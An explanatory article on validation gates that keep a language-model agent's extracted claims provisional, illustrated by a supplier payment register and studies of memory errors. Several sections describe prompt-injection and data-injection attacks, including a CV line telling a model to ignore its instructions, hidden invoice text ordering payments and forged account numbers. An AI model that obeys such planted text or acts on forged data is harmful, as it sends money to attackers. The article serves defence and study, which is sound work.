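# Gating a model's claims before they enter an agent's trusted state

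## What a gate does and what it protects

An AI agent is a language model connected to other software through which it can act. Many agents read material that outsiders wrote, such as emails, invoices and web pages, and store what the model reports about it for later use. Each statement about the world that the model produces from this reading, such as an account number it extracts from an email, is a claim. A gate is a program that keeps each claim provisional until the claim meets a stated condition, called the acceptance rule. A provisional claim is recorded but has no effect on what the agent does. Once a claim meets the rule, it enters the trusted state, which is the set of records the agent acts on without checking them again.

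A company that buys from a few hundred suppliers might use an agent to read their emails and keep a register of each supplier's bank account number, the due date of each invoice and a category for each message (invoice, reminder or change of details). When an invoice falls due, the agent pays it to the account listed in the register.

The model in this agent can only produce text. To do anything else, it writes a tool call, a short structured request that names a program and the values to run it with. The surrounding software runs the program and returns the result. Fetching an email, changing a row in the register and making a payment all take tool calls. A payment is also a consequential action, because its effects matter outside the agent.

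At any moment, the model works from its context, a single stretch of text containing the company's instructions, the current request and the results of earlier tool calls. Schwarz (2025), in *Unvalidated Trust*, compares the context to a short-term working memory. In this company's agent, the context empties when a task ends, but the register keeps its records. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Always-On Agents*, a survey of 435 works, that an agent that starts each task from nothing is well behaved if its current prompt is clean and its current tool calls are legitimate. Once old records can influence new actions, a clean prompt is no longer strong evidence that the agent will behave well.

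### One email, with and without a gate

On 3 June an email arrives from the address of a supplier, Harlow Paper. It contains a scanned invoice for £18,400, due on 30 June, and a note that the firm has changed banks. The new account number on the scan is 40718265.

Without a gate, the agent fetches the email and the model turns it into a record: Harlow Paper, account 40718265, due 30 June, change of details. A second tool call writes the record to the register, replacing the old account number, and the task ends. On 30 June a new task begins with the instruction to pay whatever is due. The email is not in the new task's context. The agent looks up Harlow Paper in the register, finds the new account number and calls the payment tool. The call looks normal because the company asked for it, the supplier exists and the amount matches an invoice.

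The claim became trusted on 3 June, when the agent wrote it to the register, not on 30 June, when the money left. The write turned 40718265 from a number in somebody's email into a row that looks the same as one a clerk entered after telephoning the supplier. Schwarz calls this "trust inheritance", where a later component accepts an earlier one's output without doing its own check.

With a gate, the model has no tool that writes to the register. Its record goes to the gate, which checks each field separately. The due date agrees with the payment terms on file, so the gate accepts it. The account number differs from the one on file, so the gate leaves the old number in place and holds the new one with a note of which message it came from. The company's rule for bank details might require an employee to call the supplier, on a telephone number the company had before the email arrived, and ask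 them to read out the account number. Meanwhile, the payment tool takes account numbers only from the register and skips any supplier with a change pending. The gate writes the new number to the register if Harlow Paper confirms it, and rejects it if Harlow Paper knows nothing about the change. This process requires a telephone call and may make a payment late.

The gate here is ordinary code followed by human review. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C recommends relying more on deterministic safeguards outside the model, such as this code, than on attempts to keep bad text from reaching the model.

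One reason to check in June's first week, rather than simply watch the payments, is that every later task reads the register, so one bad row can spoil many actions. Another is that a payment often cannot be literally undone, because the money is in an account the agent does not control. Ding and colleagues describe a general remedy in which new records go to a quarantined tier and a validation step promotes or rejects them. They call validation "the missing gate". Of the 435 works they coded, 269 deal with retrieving stored records, 200 with writing them, and 87 with validation. Most of those 87 treat validation only implicitly, as a filter at retrieval.

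### A misread digit and a false number

Suppose the scan is blurred and the model outputs 40778265, with a 7 where the invoice has a 1. The register is then wrong, even though Harlow Paper is honest and the email is genuine.

Now suppose someone has broken into Harlow Paper's mailbox and written the email. The number on the scan is 59103344, an account the attacker controls, and the model copies every digit correctly. The model's output is true as a claim about the document, but the register treats it as a claim about Harlow Paper's bank account, and that claim is false.

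Manual data entry had the same two problems. *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* (Katzke and Ruthberg, 1989) includes a working group's example of a keypunch operator. One can test whether the operator typed the data correctly, but that test does not address the broader question of whether the operator received the right data.

A second model that reads the same scan will probably catch the stray 7, but it will agree with the first model about 59103344, and the agreement will look like confirmation. The telephone call catches both faults if the employee compares the whole number and doesn't just ask whether the firm has changed banks. A misreading produces an arbitrary number, whereas an attacker chooses the number and the timing, and can try again next month with better wording. An error rate measured on honest emails therefore can't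 be used to estimate the damage from forged ones.

### Why a false number needs no instruction

Prompt injection, the best-known attack on agents, is cruder than a forged invoice. An attacker places text in material that a model reads so that the model obeys it as an instruction. David C describes a recruiter whose system scores CVs, and a candidate who hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the candidate for interview. In the supplier example, an attacker could add a line of white text to the invoice that orders the agent to pay every open invoice to one account.

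The weakness arises because the model receives the company's instructions and the invoice as one run of text and predicts what comes next, and nothing in that process separates instructions from data. Databases had a similar flaw, which programmers fixed by using queries that specify in advance which parts are data. Language models have no equivalent, and David C doubts that they ever will.

Defences have mostly focused on spotting or ignoring planted instructions, and they have made progress against them. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) reports that planted instructions succeeded at most 0.7% of the time against agents built on OpenAI's GPT-5.2, so it examines planted data instead.

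A false claim contains no command for a filter to detect. Schlichtkrull (2025), in *Attacks by Content*, compares two advertisements for airline tickets at £100. One tells the agent to ignore competitors even if they are cheaper. The other promises to refund 90% of the price after three days. An agent told to find the cheapest ticket will buy the second because of the refund, and if the promise is a lie, the seller has taken the money without giving a command. "Our account number is now 59103344" works the same way. Honest suppliers send that sentence too, so a filter cannot tell from the wording whether it is false. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) tested this difficulty with pairs of business emails that differed in only one clause. Prompt Guard 2, a classifier for injected text, scored 0.59 at telling them apart, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

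Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Beyond Instruction Override* that an injection should be defined by authority rather than wording. They count planted content as an attack when it is meant to influence a decision that its source has no right to determine. In one of their 90 test cases, an agent settles a dispute over a damaged item. The user has told it to take the refund amount from the platform's order record, which authorises $899.99, but the buyer's evidence gives $1,074.99. The buyer can phrase this as an order to issue the larger refund or as a plain statement that the authorised total is $1,074.99. Both are injections under this definition, because the order record determines the refund and the buyer has no right to set it.

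How an attack is phrased affects how well defences stop it. When Zhang and colleagues ran such attacks on five models, a defence that detects and removes suspected injections cut the success rate to 2.4% for attacks that set the agent a goal, but attacks that asserted a false state of affairs still succeeded 12.1% of the time. A defence that restricts which tools the agent may call, and how, barely helped, with 15.4% success against 17.0% for no defence, because the agent was making a call that its task required and only the value was bad. The five models, among them Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2.5, are no longer the strongest, so these rates may be out of date. The difference between orders and statements is the more useful result, because a false account number reaches the agent as a statement.

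### Whether the source may say so, and whether it is so

A value can come from an authorized source and still be false. If the user in the refund case had asked only for the buyer's stated reason, a buyer who lied about the damage would still have been the source the user designated. Zhang and colleagues class such a lie as misinformation, which ordinarily takes independent evidence to detect. A gate can therefore check both whether a value comes from a source entitled to settle the matter and whether the value is correct.

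Whether a sender is entitled to set a value depends on the field as well as the sender. Harlow Paper may give the company Harlow Paper's account number. But if the contract allows thirty days for payment, Harlow Paper may not shorten that to a week on its own, even in a genuine email. The company decides the message category, even if the subject line says "final notice".

A value can pass either test and fail the other. A clerk at Harlow Paper who swaps two digits while typing the email sends a wrong number from an authorised source. The model's misread 7 also passes a test of the source, since the email did come from Harlow Paper. A debt collector with no standing in the matter, on the other hand, might quote Harlow Paper's number correctly. The company can still use that number if the telephone call confirms it, but the gate should record the call as the reason for accepting it, so that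 the collector's next email isn't trusted because this one was right.

For some claims, the two questions are the same. An extension of the due date to 31 July exists only if someone entitled to grant it has done so, and there is no further fact to look up. Harlow Paper's account number, by contrast, exists in a bank's records regardless of who quotes it.

William Murray, a security consultant, distinguished two grounds for trusting data in a 1987 position paper that Katzke and Ruthberg reprint. We trust tide tables because the Oceanographic Survey issues them, he wrote, and we also trust data because somebody has verified it, as when a firm counts its stock and compares the count with its records. Much current work on agents checks only the source. The validation step in Ding and colleagues checks whether a record's authority is current and whether its provenance (where it came from) is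 trusted, so it would not catch a misread digit. Zhang and colleagues note the same limit in systems that label values by source or separate the model that reads from the model that acts. These systems do not by themselves establish that the content is true.

Some evidence suggests that the two checks work better together. Schlichtkrull gave 19 models 60 invented scenarios in which an agent had to decide whether to pass a misleading document on to its user. With no protection, the models passed on between 61.7% and 98.3% of the documents. A fact-check lowered the range to 3.3–76.7%, a warning about the source to 0–50%, and both together to 0–31.7%. The warning lowered the rate more than the fact-check did in every model. These rates may overstate the warning's benefit, though, because they cover only misleading documents, and an agent that refused every document would score 0%.

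### Two older models

Computer security dealt with bad data in trusted records long before language models. Kenneth Biba's integrity model, in MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), bars information from flowing from less trusted data to more trusted data. Under its strict policy, a program may read only data at least as trusted as itself and change only data no more trusted than itself, which prevents that flow even through a chain of reads and writes. Taken literally, the rule would stop any supplier's email from ever changing the register. David Clark and David Wilson objected in 1987, in a paper that Katzke and Ruthberg also reprint, that data entry is the most common thing a business system does and that Biba's model left it to a security officer or a specially trusted process. Their rule admits outside data through a certified procedure that must either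 convert the input into valid data or reject it. The certification must hold for every possible input, which for an agent's gate includes an account number chosen by an attacker.

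## Measuring what a stored error does later

A gate takes staff time and delays some payments. Whether it is worth using depends on how much harm a wrong record does once the agent has stored it. Since 2025, several groups have measured this harm for accidental errors, rather than records planted by an attacker, in assistants that remember conversations and agents that remember past tasks. None studied a payment register, so their numbers apply to one only roughly.

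### Agents that copy their own past work

In an early study, *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) ran three agents on 1,200 to 2,392 tasks each. One agent wrote code to answer questions about hospital records, one planned a car's path, and one identified the type of attack in network traffic. Most runs used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. After each task, the agent could save the task and its own solution. For each new task, it looked up the most similar saved tasks and used them and their solutions as worked examples.

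The agents started from the same saved examples and then followed one of four policies. Their success rates were:

| What the agent saved | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Everything | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| What a language model judged good | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| What matched the known correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

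Saving everything did worse than saving nothing new, although the difference was negligible for network attacks. Xiong and colleagues attribute this to what they call experience following. The more a new task resembles a saved one, the more the agent's output resembles the saved output. A saved mistake therefore leads to a similar mistake, which the agent may save in turn. To check this, they compared the driving agent with a version that retrieved the same examples but saw the correct paths in place of the agent's own. The gap between the two versions widened over time when the agent saved everything or when a language model chose what to save, but it closed under the strictest policy.

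The bottom row of the table overstates how well a real gate would perform, because that policy could look up the correct answers. A language model judge is closer to what a company could deploy. It nearly doubled the success rate on hospital records, but the driving agent did worse with it than when saving nothing new, so an unreliable gate can do more harm than one that lets nothing in.

### Which step goes wrong

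A success rate on finished tasks doesn't show where an error began. In *HaluMem*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026) therefore separately scored how well memory systems (software that keeps notes on past conversations for a model to consult) extract facts from a conversation, update old facts and answer questions. They generated long conversations for 20 invented users, with about 15,000 facts to store and 3,467 questions, and used GPT-4o to grade the results. They tested six systems, one of which did not expose its extracted notes for scoring.

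In the shorter version of the test, the other five scored between 32% and 62% for the accuracy of what they stored. MemOS stored 74% of the facts it should have, the highest share, but it was also the worst at ignoring false details that the assistant mentioned and the user never confirmed. It ignored only 45% of them. Memobase ignored 81%, but it stored only 15% of the facts it should have. Anyone who sets an acceptance rule faces the same trade-off between missing true claims and letting in false ones.

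The systems did worse at updating, making between 5% and 62% of the required updates correctly. Almost all the failures were missed updates. Wrong updates stayed below 1.2%, but that is only partly reassuring, because a system that never stored the old fact rarely went on to change it. The systems answered between 35% and 67% of the final questions correctly, and those that extracted and updated well tended to answer well. *HaluMem* shares some contributors with MemOS, the top scorer, so the ranking calls for some caution, but every system missed many updates.

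For the supplier register, a missed update means Harlow Paper really has changed banks but the agent keeps paying the old account. A gate can't catch this if the model never extracted the new account number, because no claim reaches the gate.

### Following one wrong value to the answer

Systems that extract badly may also answer badly for other reasons, so in *MemDoctor*, Jiang, Liao and colleagues (2026) planted errors to find out what a single wrong record does. Their memory system used Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, an open model that reads text and images, to keep notes on 20 sets of conversations that included photographs. For each test, they picked a question that the system answered correctly and changed the notes behind it to give a plausible wrong value. They then replayed the rest of the conversation, letting the system merge the altered notes with newer ones, and asked the question again.

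Replaying a conversation changes a model's output a little even when no fact has changed. Each test was therefore run a second time with a harmless edit that only reordered the sentences in the same notes, and the difference between the two runs was counted as the effect of the error.

Jiang and colleagues planted 133 wrong values this way. The system then answered wrongly 45% of the time, against 2% after the harmless edit, a rise of 43 percentage points (95% confidence interval 35 to 53). At the end of the conversation, 80% of the wrong values were still in memory. The system retrieved an altered note in every case and quoted one as evidence in 97% of its wrong answers. Removing facts did less damage than falsifying them, with 130 omissions raising failures by 25 points. As a further check, the researchers restored only the original fact in each case where a planted error of any kind had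 led to a wrong answer, and 209 of the 267 wrong answers became right. Nearly all the others were due to chance or also occurred after the harmless edit.

The 43 points apply only to errors that changed the system's answer at the start. The researchers kept an edit only if the system gave the planted value when it read the altered notes alone, so the sample excludes records too garbled to be believed.

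A quoted record can mislead anyone who audits the agent afterwards. A payment to 59103344 would match the quoted register row, even if the stored number were wrong. In *MemDoctor*, a model reviewing its own answers with no hint that they were wrong found no fault in two thirds of the cases with a planted wrong value. When told that an answer was wrong, it mostly attributed the error to its own reasoning, because the record it had cited seemed to support the answer.

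### Why a second record matters so much

The damage depended heavily on whether the right value was available elsewhere. In 75 of the 133 cases, no other note or photograph could supply it, and the wrong value raised the failure rate by 68 percentage points, from 3% to 71%. In the other 58 cases, the rate rose by 10 points, from 2% to 12%. Omissions raised it by 59 points when the value was unavailable elsewhere and by 5 points when it was available.

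When the altered note is the only one on the subject, the model has nothing to check it against. A second note gives the model a correct value to use, or at least a disagreement to notice. But part of the gap between these cases comes from the method. Jiang and colleagues decided whether other evidence existed by asking the system the question immediately after the edit and seeing whether it still answered correctly, so cases that passed were bound to do better later. The experiment still shows that this protection mostly lasted through the rest of the conversation, and that a wrong value with no competing evidence led to a wrong answer about seven times in ten.

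A payment register's design puts it among the 75 unprotected cases, because it has only one active account number per supplier. An agent that overwrites that number destroys what may be the only correct copy it can reach. The gate described earlier leaves the old number in place while it holds the new one, so the two can still be compared.

Extra copies help only if they have separate origins. Suppose the agent copies 59103344 from one forged email into the register, a contact note and a summary of June's correspondence. Its three records then agree, but all are wrong. Jiang and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem, since a check against memory will pass when every record repeats the same mistake. They expect that catching it will take a signal from outside the memory, such as the telephone call.

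### From a wrong record to a wrong rule

Correcting a bad row in the register may not fix the agent's later behavior, because many agents also write general lessons for themselves from past tasks, and those lessons can contain the same error. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) distinguishes reusing an error from reproducing it. An agent reuses an error when it looks up a faulty record and acts on it. It reproduces an error when it acts on a faulty lesson, logs what it did, and later draws a new lesson with the same fault from that log.

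Suppose the company's agent has stored the lesson that an email is enough to change a supplier's bank details. In June it follows the lesson for three suppliers who all happen to be honest, and logs three successful payments. An employee notices the lesson in July and deletes it. In August the agent reviews its logs and writes the lesson again, now with three successes to support it. Wang and colleagues formalize the point that deleting a lesson changes neither the logs made under its influence nor any lessons already derived from those logs.

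The evidence that storing lessons hurts is stronger than the evidence that errors reproduce in this way. Wang and colleagues compared agents that wrote guidance for the task at hand and then discarded it with agents that stored it for later. Agents that discarded the guidance did better in all four comparisons. With Llama 4 Scout, agents succeeded on 54.7% of simulated household tasks when they discarded the guidance and 26.7% when they stored it. With Qwen3-Coder-Next, the figures were 96.0% and 92.7%.

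If bad lessons reproduce, lessons with a bad ancestor should more often be bad themselves. This was so in most of six settings, and the largest gap was 55 points. But a lesson counted as bad if tasks that retrieved it succeeded less often than tasks that did not, which could also happen if the agent retrieved it for harder tasks. The data also lack the group sizes. Reproduction is a plausible mechanism, but nobody has yet shown how often it happens.

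Gating lessons had mixed results. In a simulated web shop, having GPT-5.5 screen new lessons raised the success rate of an agent that relied on stored lessons from 38.7% to 46.0%. But giving the screened lessons to the agent that normally discarded its guidance cut its success rate from 56.0% to 44.0%. A lesson that is sound for the task that produced it can be wrong for the next one, whereas Harlow Paper's account number is right for every Harlow Paper invoice until the firm changes banks. Gating account numbers still leaves a way around the gate if the agent can write its own rules about when to trust an email.

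### Stores that repair or entrench their errors

As an agent adds notes to its store, correct ones might come to outnumber an early mistake, or copies of the mistake might come to outnumber the correct notes. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, tested this with a simple store. It began with ten notes giving one figure for an invented company, and the false notes differed from the true ones by a single digit, like the misread 7 in Harlow Paper's number. At each step, a program drew eight notes at random, asked the model a plain question about the figure, and added the answer to the store as a new note. The program never removed notes, so after 150 steps the store held 160.

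In the main experiment, nine of the ten starting notes were false. Five fairly small open models completed a total of 220 runs. The store ended mostly false in 173 runs, mostly clean in 39, and somewhere in between in 8. An average would be misleading because hardly any run ended near it.

Two runs of the same model, Gemma 3 27B, ended very differently, although seven of the first eight notes drawn in each were false. In one run the model still gave the true figure, and 7% of the notes in the store were false at the end. In the other it repeated the false figure, and 99% were false at the end. Each answer changes the mix of notes the program draws from next, and the models tended to repeat the false figure more often when they saw more false notes. Chen and colleagues could usually predict the outcome after two or three steps, but they can't explain why it settles so early.

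A run can end with mostly false notes even when most of its notes were true at the start. With one model, this happened in half of 20 runs that started with one false note among ten. Larger models also had this problem. In a set of runs with frontier models, 85% ended with mostly false notes, including all 20 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a leading model in 2025.

Models are somewhat less likely to repeat a stored error about a fact they know well. Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with capital cities. When every note the model saw was false, models repeated the error 71% of the time for the third of the facts they knew least well, and 41% of the time for the third they knew best. No model learned Harlow Paper's bank account in training, so an account number is closer to the invented figure than to a famous capital.

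Chen and colleagues also tried a gate that admitted notes by majority agreement. It helped or made no difference when one starting note in ten was false. When nine in ten were false, it kept out the corrections, and every model's store ended about 99% false. Comparing new claims with stored ones protects the stored claims, even false ones. If the wrong number, 59103344, is already in the register, the comparison will flag Harlow Paper's real number as suspicious.

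Adding verified notes worked better, especially early on. In a smaller experiment with just 15 runs per schedule, 47% of runs without these notes ended mostly false. Fifteen true notes cut this to 20% when added at the start, but only to 40% when added at the end. A repeat with 220 runs per schedule gave the same ordering.

These percentages depend on how the store works. Real memory systems usually search for the most similar notes instead of drawing at random. When Chen and colleagues switched to such a search, the share of runs that began with one false note and ended mostly false fell from 53% to 3%. Runs that began with nine false notes all ended mostly false. The store also never deleted anything, whereas a register overwrites its rows, so a row overwritten with a false value holds no true entry to recover from. The experiment is therefore a closer match for the notes and summaries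 an agent keeps alongside its register than for the register itself.

### When the right record still gives a wrong answer

Checking records before they enter memory does not prevent an agent from misusing them later. *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested assistants on memories that can be accurate and still mislead. In one example, a user says that their school taught them the Great Wall is visible from space, and later asks whether it is. The stored note correctly records what the user said, so a gate should accept it, but a model that treats the note as evidence about the wall will give the wrong answer.

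Xiang and colleagues examined the errors of three memory systems, Mem0, A-Mem and LightMem, with the small model Qwen3-8B writing the answers. In each, 61–62% of the errors came after the system had retrieved the relevant memory. They designed the questions to make memories tempting to misuse, so these figures don't estimate how often this happens in ordinary use. In four older benchmarks, most errors came from failing to retrieve the needed memory. Accuracy also depended on the answering model. When given the whole conversation and asked to apply a preference that the user had since changed, Qwen3-8B was right 28% of the time and the stronger DeepSeek-V4-Flash 78%.

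Retrieving old and new versions of a fact together was a particular problem. With Mem0, Qwen3-8B answered 53% of questions about updated preferences correctly when the system retrieved only the new preference, and 26% when it retrieved the old one as well. The second record that protected the answer in *MemDoctor* held the right value, whereas this one was out of date. Keeping Harlow Paper's previous account number helps spot a suspicious change, but it is risky if a model has to pick between two numbers when an invoice falls due. The register can avoid this choice by marking one number as active and having the payment tool read only that one.

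Telling the model to be careful was a poor substitute. When Xiang and colleagues instructed DeepSeek-V4-Flash to use memories only where appropriate, it scored higher on questions where a memory conflicted with evidence, by about 32 points when it had the whole conversation. But it scored 13 to 21 points lower on questions where it should have used the memory. Asking "Are you sure?" lowered average accuracy in all four set-ups they tried.

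Besides the planted errors, Jiang and colleagues examined the ordinary mistakes of a system built on a 4-billion-parameter model, which got 467 of 1,711 questions wrong. They traced 394 of these failures to a particular step: 18% to writing, 10% to updating, 34% to retrieval and 38% to answering. Even a perfect gate would have prevented less than the 28% that began in writing or updating, because some of those failures came from facts that the system left out, and a gate cannot add missing facts. The proportions could be quite different for payments, since an agent that looks up one supplier in a register should have far fewer retrieval failures than an assistant searching old conversations.

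A gate that checks numbers only when they are stored also can't catch one that becomes wrong later. If Harlow Paper closes its account in September and tells nobody, the register will be wrong even though the employee made the call and heard the correct number. The gate won't stop the agent from paying an invoice twice, or from paying Harlow Paper for another supplier's invoice. Preventing these errors takes a check at the time of payment.

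## Defining claims, verdicts and the waiting list

The first step in building a gate is to list every field the agent stores and decide where each value comes from. Software can copy some values, such as the time an email arrived, and calculate others, such as a due date thirty days after the invoice date. Only the rest need a language model, which limits the values the model can misread.

### Fields that software should fill in

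Microsoft's *Separating Deterministic Extraction from AI Inference in Industrial Summarization* (2026) describes a team that skipped this step at first. Its prototype turned industrial shift logs into summaries for the next crew, a compliance dashboard and an audit trail. The prototype gave a model the whole log in one prompt and asked for the whole summary. Every summary was well-formed data, but none had content in every required section. A crew could open one and find no pending tasks because the model had left them out.

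The team then listed every field of the summary in a spreadsheet and checked whether the log already contained its value. It did for over half of the fields, including timestamps and the severity levels that operators had assigned. The team used the results to build a registry, which marks whether software must copy a field from the log or a model must interpret it, as with whether a problem was still active. The model now supplies only the fields that need interpretation, and it cites the identifier of the relevant log entry with each answer. If the model also returns a value for a copied field, the program uses the log's value and records the disagreement.

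On 15 synthetic logs, the share of complete summaries rose from 0% to 47% with this design, then to 73% and 100% after further fixes. These figures measure whether the sections were present, not whether the model's interpretations were right. The later fixes all dealt with missing information. Every summary that still failed at 47% came from a shift whose operator had logged no system conditions, and the program had left sections blank. Microsoft solved this by adding an entry that states what the program examined and that it found nothing, so a reader can tell a quiet shift from a fault.

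The supplier agent can likewise create an entry for every field of every email, even if the entry is "no account number found". A simple program can then search the emails for eight-digit strings and flag any email that contains one when the model reported no account number. That would catch some missed updates that would otherwise never reach the gate.

*Eywa* (2026) describes a memory system with a similar safeguard. Before any model runs, ordinary code extracts the dates, amounts and identifiers from a message, and the system later checks the model's facts against them. In one audit it rejected 11 of 132 candidate facts, most often because the source text gave too little support or the model had invented a value. About two thirds of the candidates contained no date, amount or similar value, so the system used looser checks for those, such as how much their wording overlapped with the source.

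Harlow Paper's invoice is a scan with no text to copy, so a model has to read the image. Copying also doesn't protect against a forged email.

### Claims and verdicts in GAMMA

The fields left to the model need tests with defined sets of possible outcomes. *GAMMA* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) works these out for a simulated robot arm whose tasks depend on things no longer in view. In one task, the arm must press two buttons and then, after the containers have swapped places, pick up the one that hides a red cube.

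The system works in ticks of 16 control steps. At each tick, an object detector lists the coordinates of every relevant object in five camera frames. A vision-language model, the writer, then writes a line of text describing any change, or nothing. Another model, the reasoner, reads the stored lines but receives no images. It names the next subgoal, such as pressing the second button, and a separate control model moves the arm. A false line can therefore send the arm to the wrong container.

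GAMMA distinguishes three types of claim:

- An **event claim** reports that something happened, such as a container moving from one place to another.
- A **progress claim** reports that a step of the task is finished, which would let the plan advance.
- A **grounding claim** ties a role to a coordinate, such as the position of the container that hides the red cube.

Ordinary code tests the claims against the detector's output. It admits a button press, for example, once the arm has covered the button for several consecutive frames. For a coordinate, it checks whether the detector currently finds an object of the right class there. Each test ends in one of four verdicts, which the program applies like this:

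```
at each tick:
    for each claim on the waiting list, and each new claim:
        run the test for that type of claim on the current evidence
        unless the verdict is DEFER, take the claim off the waiting list

        ADMIT:    add the claim to the record
                  if it is a progress claim, advance the plan one step
        CORRECT:  add a repaired version of the claim to the record
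        DEFER:    keep the claim on the waiting list; change nothing else
        REJECT:   discard the claim

    choose the next subgoal from the record
```

A correction replaces a bad coordinate with one the evidence supports, usually the position of the nearest detected object of the right class. The gate rejects immediate repeats and any claim on a subject the designers have reserved for software. The waiting list, which Liu and colleagues call the pending set, has no size limit or expiry date.

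The record is append-only, meaning the program adds lines but never edits or summarises them. The median is eight lines per attempt, which is short enough for a person to compare each line with the frames behind it. GAMMA mainly used its tests for event claims to shape the writer's training data. The only check it lists for these claims during operation discards repeats. A false claim, such as a container move that never happened, could therefore enter the record and stay there permanently.

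### One deferred button press

In one attempt at the two-button task, the writer reported at step 128 that the arm had pressed the first button. The detector could still find the button in those frames, so the gate deferred the claim. The record did not change, and the reasoner repeated its instruction to press the first button. At step 144 the claim passed its test. The gate added it to the record, the reasoner moved on to the second button, and the arm completed the task.

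The writer was right at step 128. The simulator's own planner, which has access to the true state of the scene, had moved on to the second button by step 112. The gate held back a true claim for 16 steps because the required evidence had not appeared. The delay did little harm here, since the arm spent slightly longer at the first button.

MemER, an earlier system with no such gate, made the opposite mistake on the same scene. It moved on to the second button at step 64, but the simulator did not register its first press until step 144, and it failed the task. Liu and colleagues found that their own writer also tended to report a press around the time presses usually finish, whether or not it had evidence of one.

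### What each verdict contributed

Liu and colleagues measured the gate's effect by switching off one verdict at a time across 16 tasks, with a reported 90 attempts at each. The writer and reasoner used a 9-billion-parameter model, and later a 0.8-billion-parameter one.

| Version | Average success | Where most of the loss fell |
|---|---|---|
| Full gate | 66.0% | |
| Without defer | 62.7% | Two button tasks: 84.4% to 56.7%, and 35.6% to 13.1% |
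| Without reject | 55.1% | Three tasks: 98.9% to 3.3%, 56.7% to 6.7%, and 35.5% to 13.5% |
| Without correct | 65.0% | Three tasks, by 4 to 7 points each |
| No gate | 51.2% | |
| Small model, full gate | 57.4% | |
| Small model, no gate | 32.3% | |

Removing "reject" did the most damage, but the verdict's name is misleading. The three tasks in that row account for about 96% of the loss, and in all three a program replaces the model's claim with its own reading. Two of them require the robot to copy a path it has watched. The writer identified the direction of movement no better than chance, even after training on 1,600 recordings and six attempts to present the evidence differently. A short program computes it from the pixels instead. In the third task, the program counts a moving cube's arrivals at a target, predicts the next one and times the button press. Most of the gain credited to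 rejection therefore comes from assigning those fields to software, as Microsoft's registry does.

The programs also depend on regularities of the simulation, such as each stroke of a path lasting exactly 50 frames, so a real robot would need new programs.

The small model with the gate did better than the larger model without it. Its gain of 25.1 points falls to 17.8 on the 13 tasks where both model sizes used the same evidence-reading programs. The one-point effect of "correct" may be unreliable, because some of the per-task rates behind these averages, such as 95.9%, cannot come from 90 attempts.

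Another benchmark had 26 simulated kitchen tasks in which the order of steps was fixed and the writer only had to report when each step was finished. The checks scored 38.8% with the writer and 38.7% without it, so the model's claims added nothing here. But when the gate admitted a claim as soon as it passed the test instead of waiting two more ticks, success fell to 19.2%, though on fewer attempts. The claims were correct, but the next step began before the arm had finished moving. The register would have the same kind of problem if Harlow Paper truthfully wrote in June that its new account opens in July.

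### Hypotheses that lead to an inspection

A claim on GAMMA's waiting list stays there until the camera happens to capture the evidence. *OntoAct* (Lee, Kang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the missing evidence to decide what the agent should look at next. Its agent uses old maintenance records to repair faults in a simulated factory. A language model proposes explanations, and a program keeps them separate from the facts it has admitted. A programming language can enforce the same separation by giving proposals and facts different types.

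Suppose a machine has stopped and the storage unit that supplies it is empty. The records suggest refilling the storage if nothing is flowing into it, but nobody has checked the inflow. The program marks the hypothesis as open, and the model can request an inspection of the conveyor. If nothing is arriving, the hypothesis becomes confirmed and can justify a refill. If material is arriving, the hypothesis becomes refuted. An unread value counts as unknown, never as false. The program rechecks every condition just before the repair. If the fault remains after the repair, the hypothesis is also refuted.

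OntoAct repaired 83.3% of 36 faults in medium-sized factories, compared with 66.7% for the next best system, and made 2.4 wrong repairs per fault instead of 11.9. These results compare whole systems, so they do not isolate the benefit of keeping hypotheses separate. After two proposals in a turn, OntoAct also sends the last one and its verdict to the program that carries out actions, even if the verdict is a block. This gap would be unacceptable in a payment gate.

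For the supplier register, the telephone call serves as the inspection. A held account number should come with an instruction to make the call, since no later email will settle whether the number is correct.

### A claim table for the supplier register

The company can now write down, for each field, where the value comes from, what would justify accepting it and what happens otherwise.

| Field or claim | Source of the value | Acceptance rule | Otherwise |
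|---|---|---|---|
| Sender's address and time received | Software copies them from the email | The copy matches the original | Report a fault |
| Supplier | Software looks up the sender's address | Exactly one supplier matches | Hold for an employee |
| Account number | Model reads it | It matches the number on file, or the supplier reads out the same number by telephone | Keep the old number and hold the new one; reject it if the supplier denies the change |
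| Due date | Model reads it; software calculates it from the contract | The two dates agree | If the model's date is earlier, correct it to the contract date; if later, hold it |
| Message category | Model picks one of three | The label is on the list, and no other field contradicts it | Put the email in an employee's inbox |
| "The supplier has confirmed the change" | Employee enters it after the call | The entry names the caller, the time and the number dialled | Reject any version that the model produces |

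The last row is a progress claim. The sender of an email may claim that the company has already confirmed the new details by telephone, and a model may repeat this as fact. As with the robot's direction of movement, the safest rule is to ignore the model's claim.

Correction works when the model's due date is too early, because the contract gives the right date. A later date could be a misreading or a real extension, so an employee has to check it. Correcting account numbers is dangerous. A program that substituted the nearest known number would fix the misread 40778265, which is one digit away from the true 40718265, if the true number were already on file. But it would also replace a genuine new number with the old one whenever the two looked alike.

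The test on the account number runs regardless of which category the model chooses for the email. If it ran only on emails labelled "change of details", one wrong label would let a new number through untested.

*What to Admit and How to Present* (2026) describes a similar division of labour for an assistant's memories. A model labels each memory with attributes such as its kind and certainty, and fixed rules then determine how the assistant may use it. When the labels leave a memory's status unclear, the rules keep constraints and current preferences but exclude beliefs and unverified facts. In the register, an email of uncertain category can still go to an employee, but an uncertain account number must stay out.

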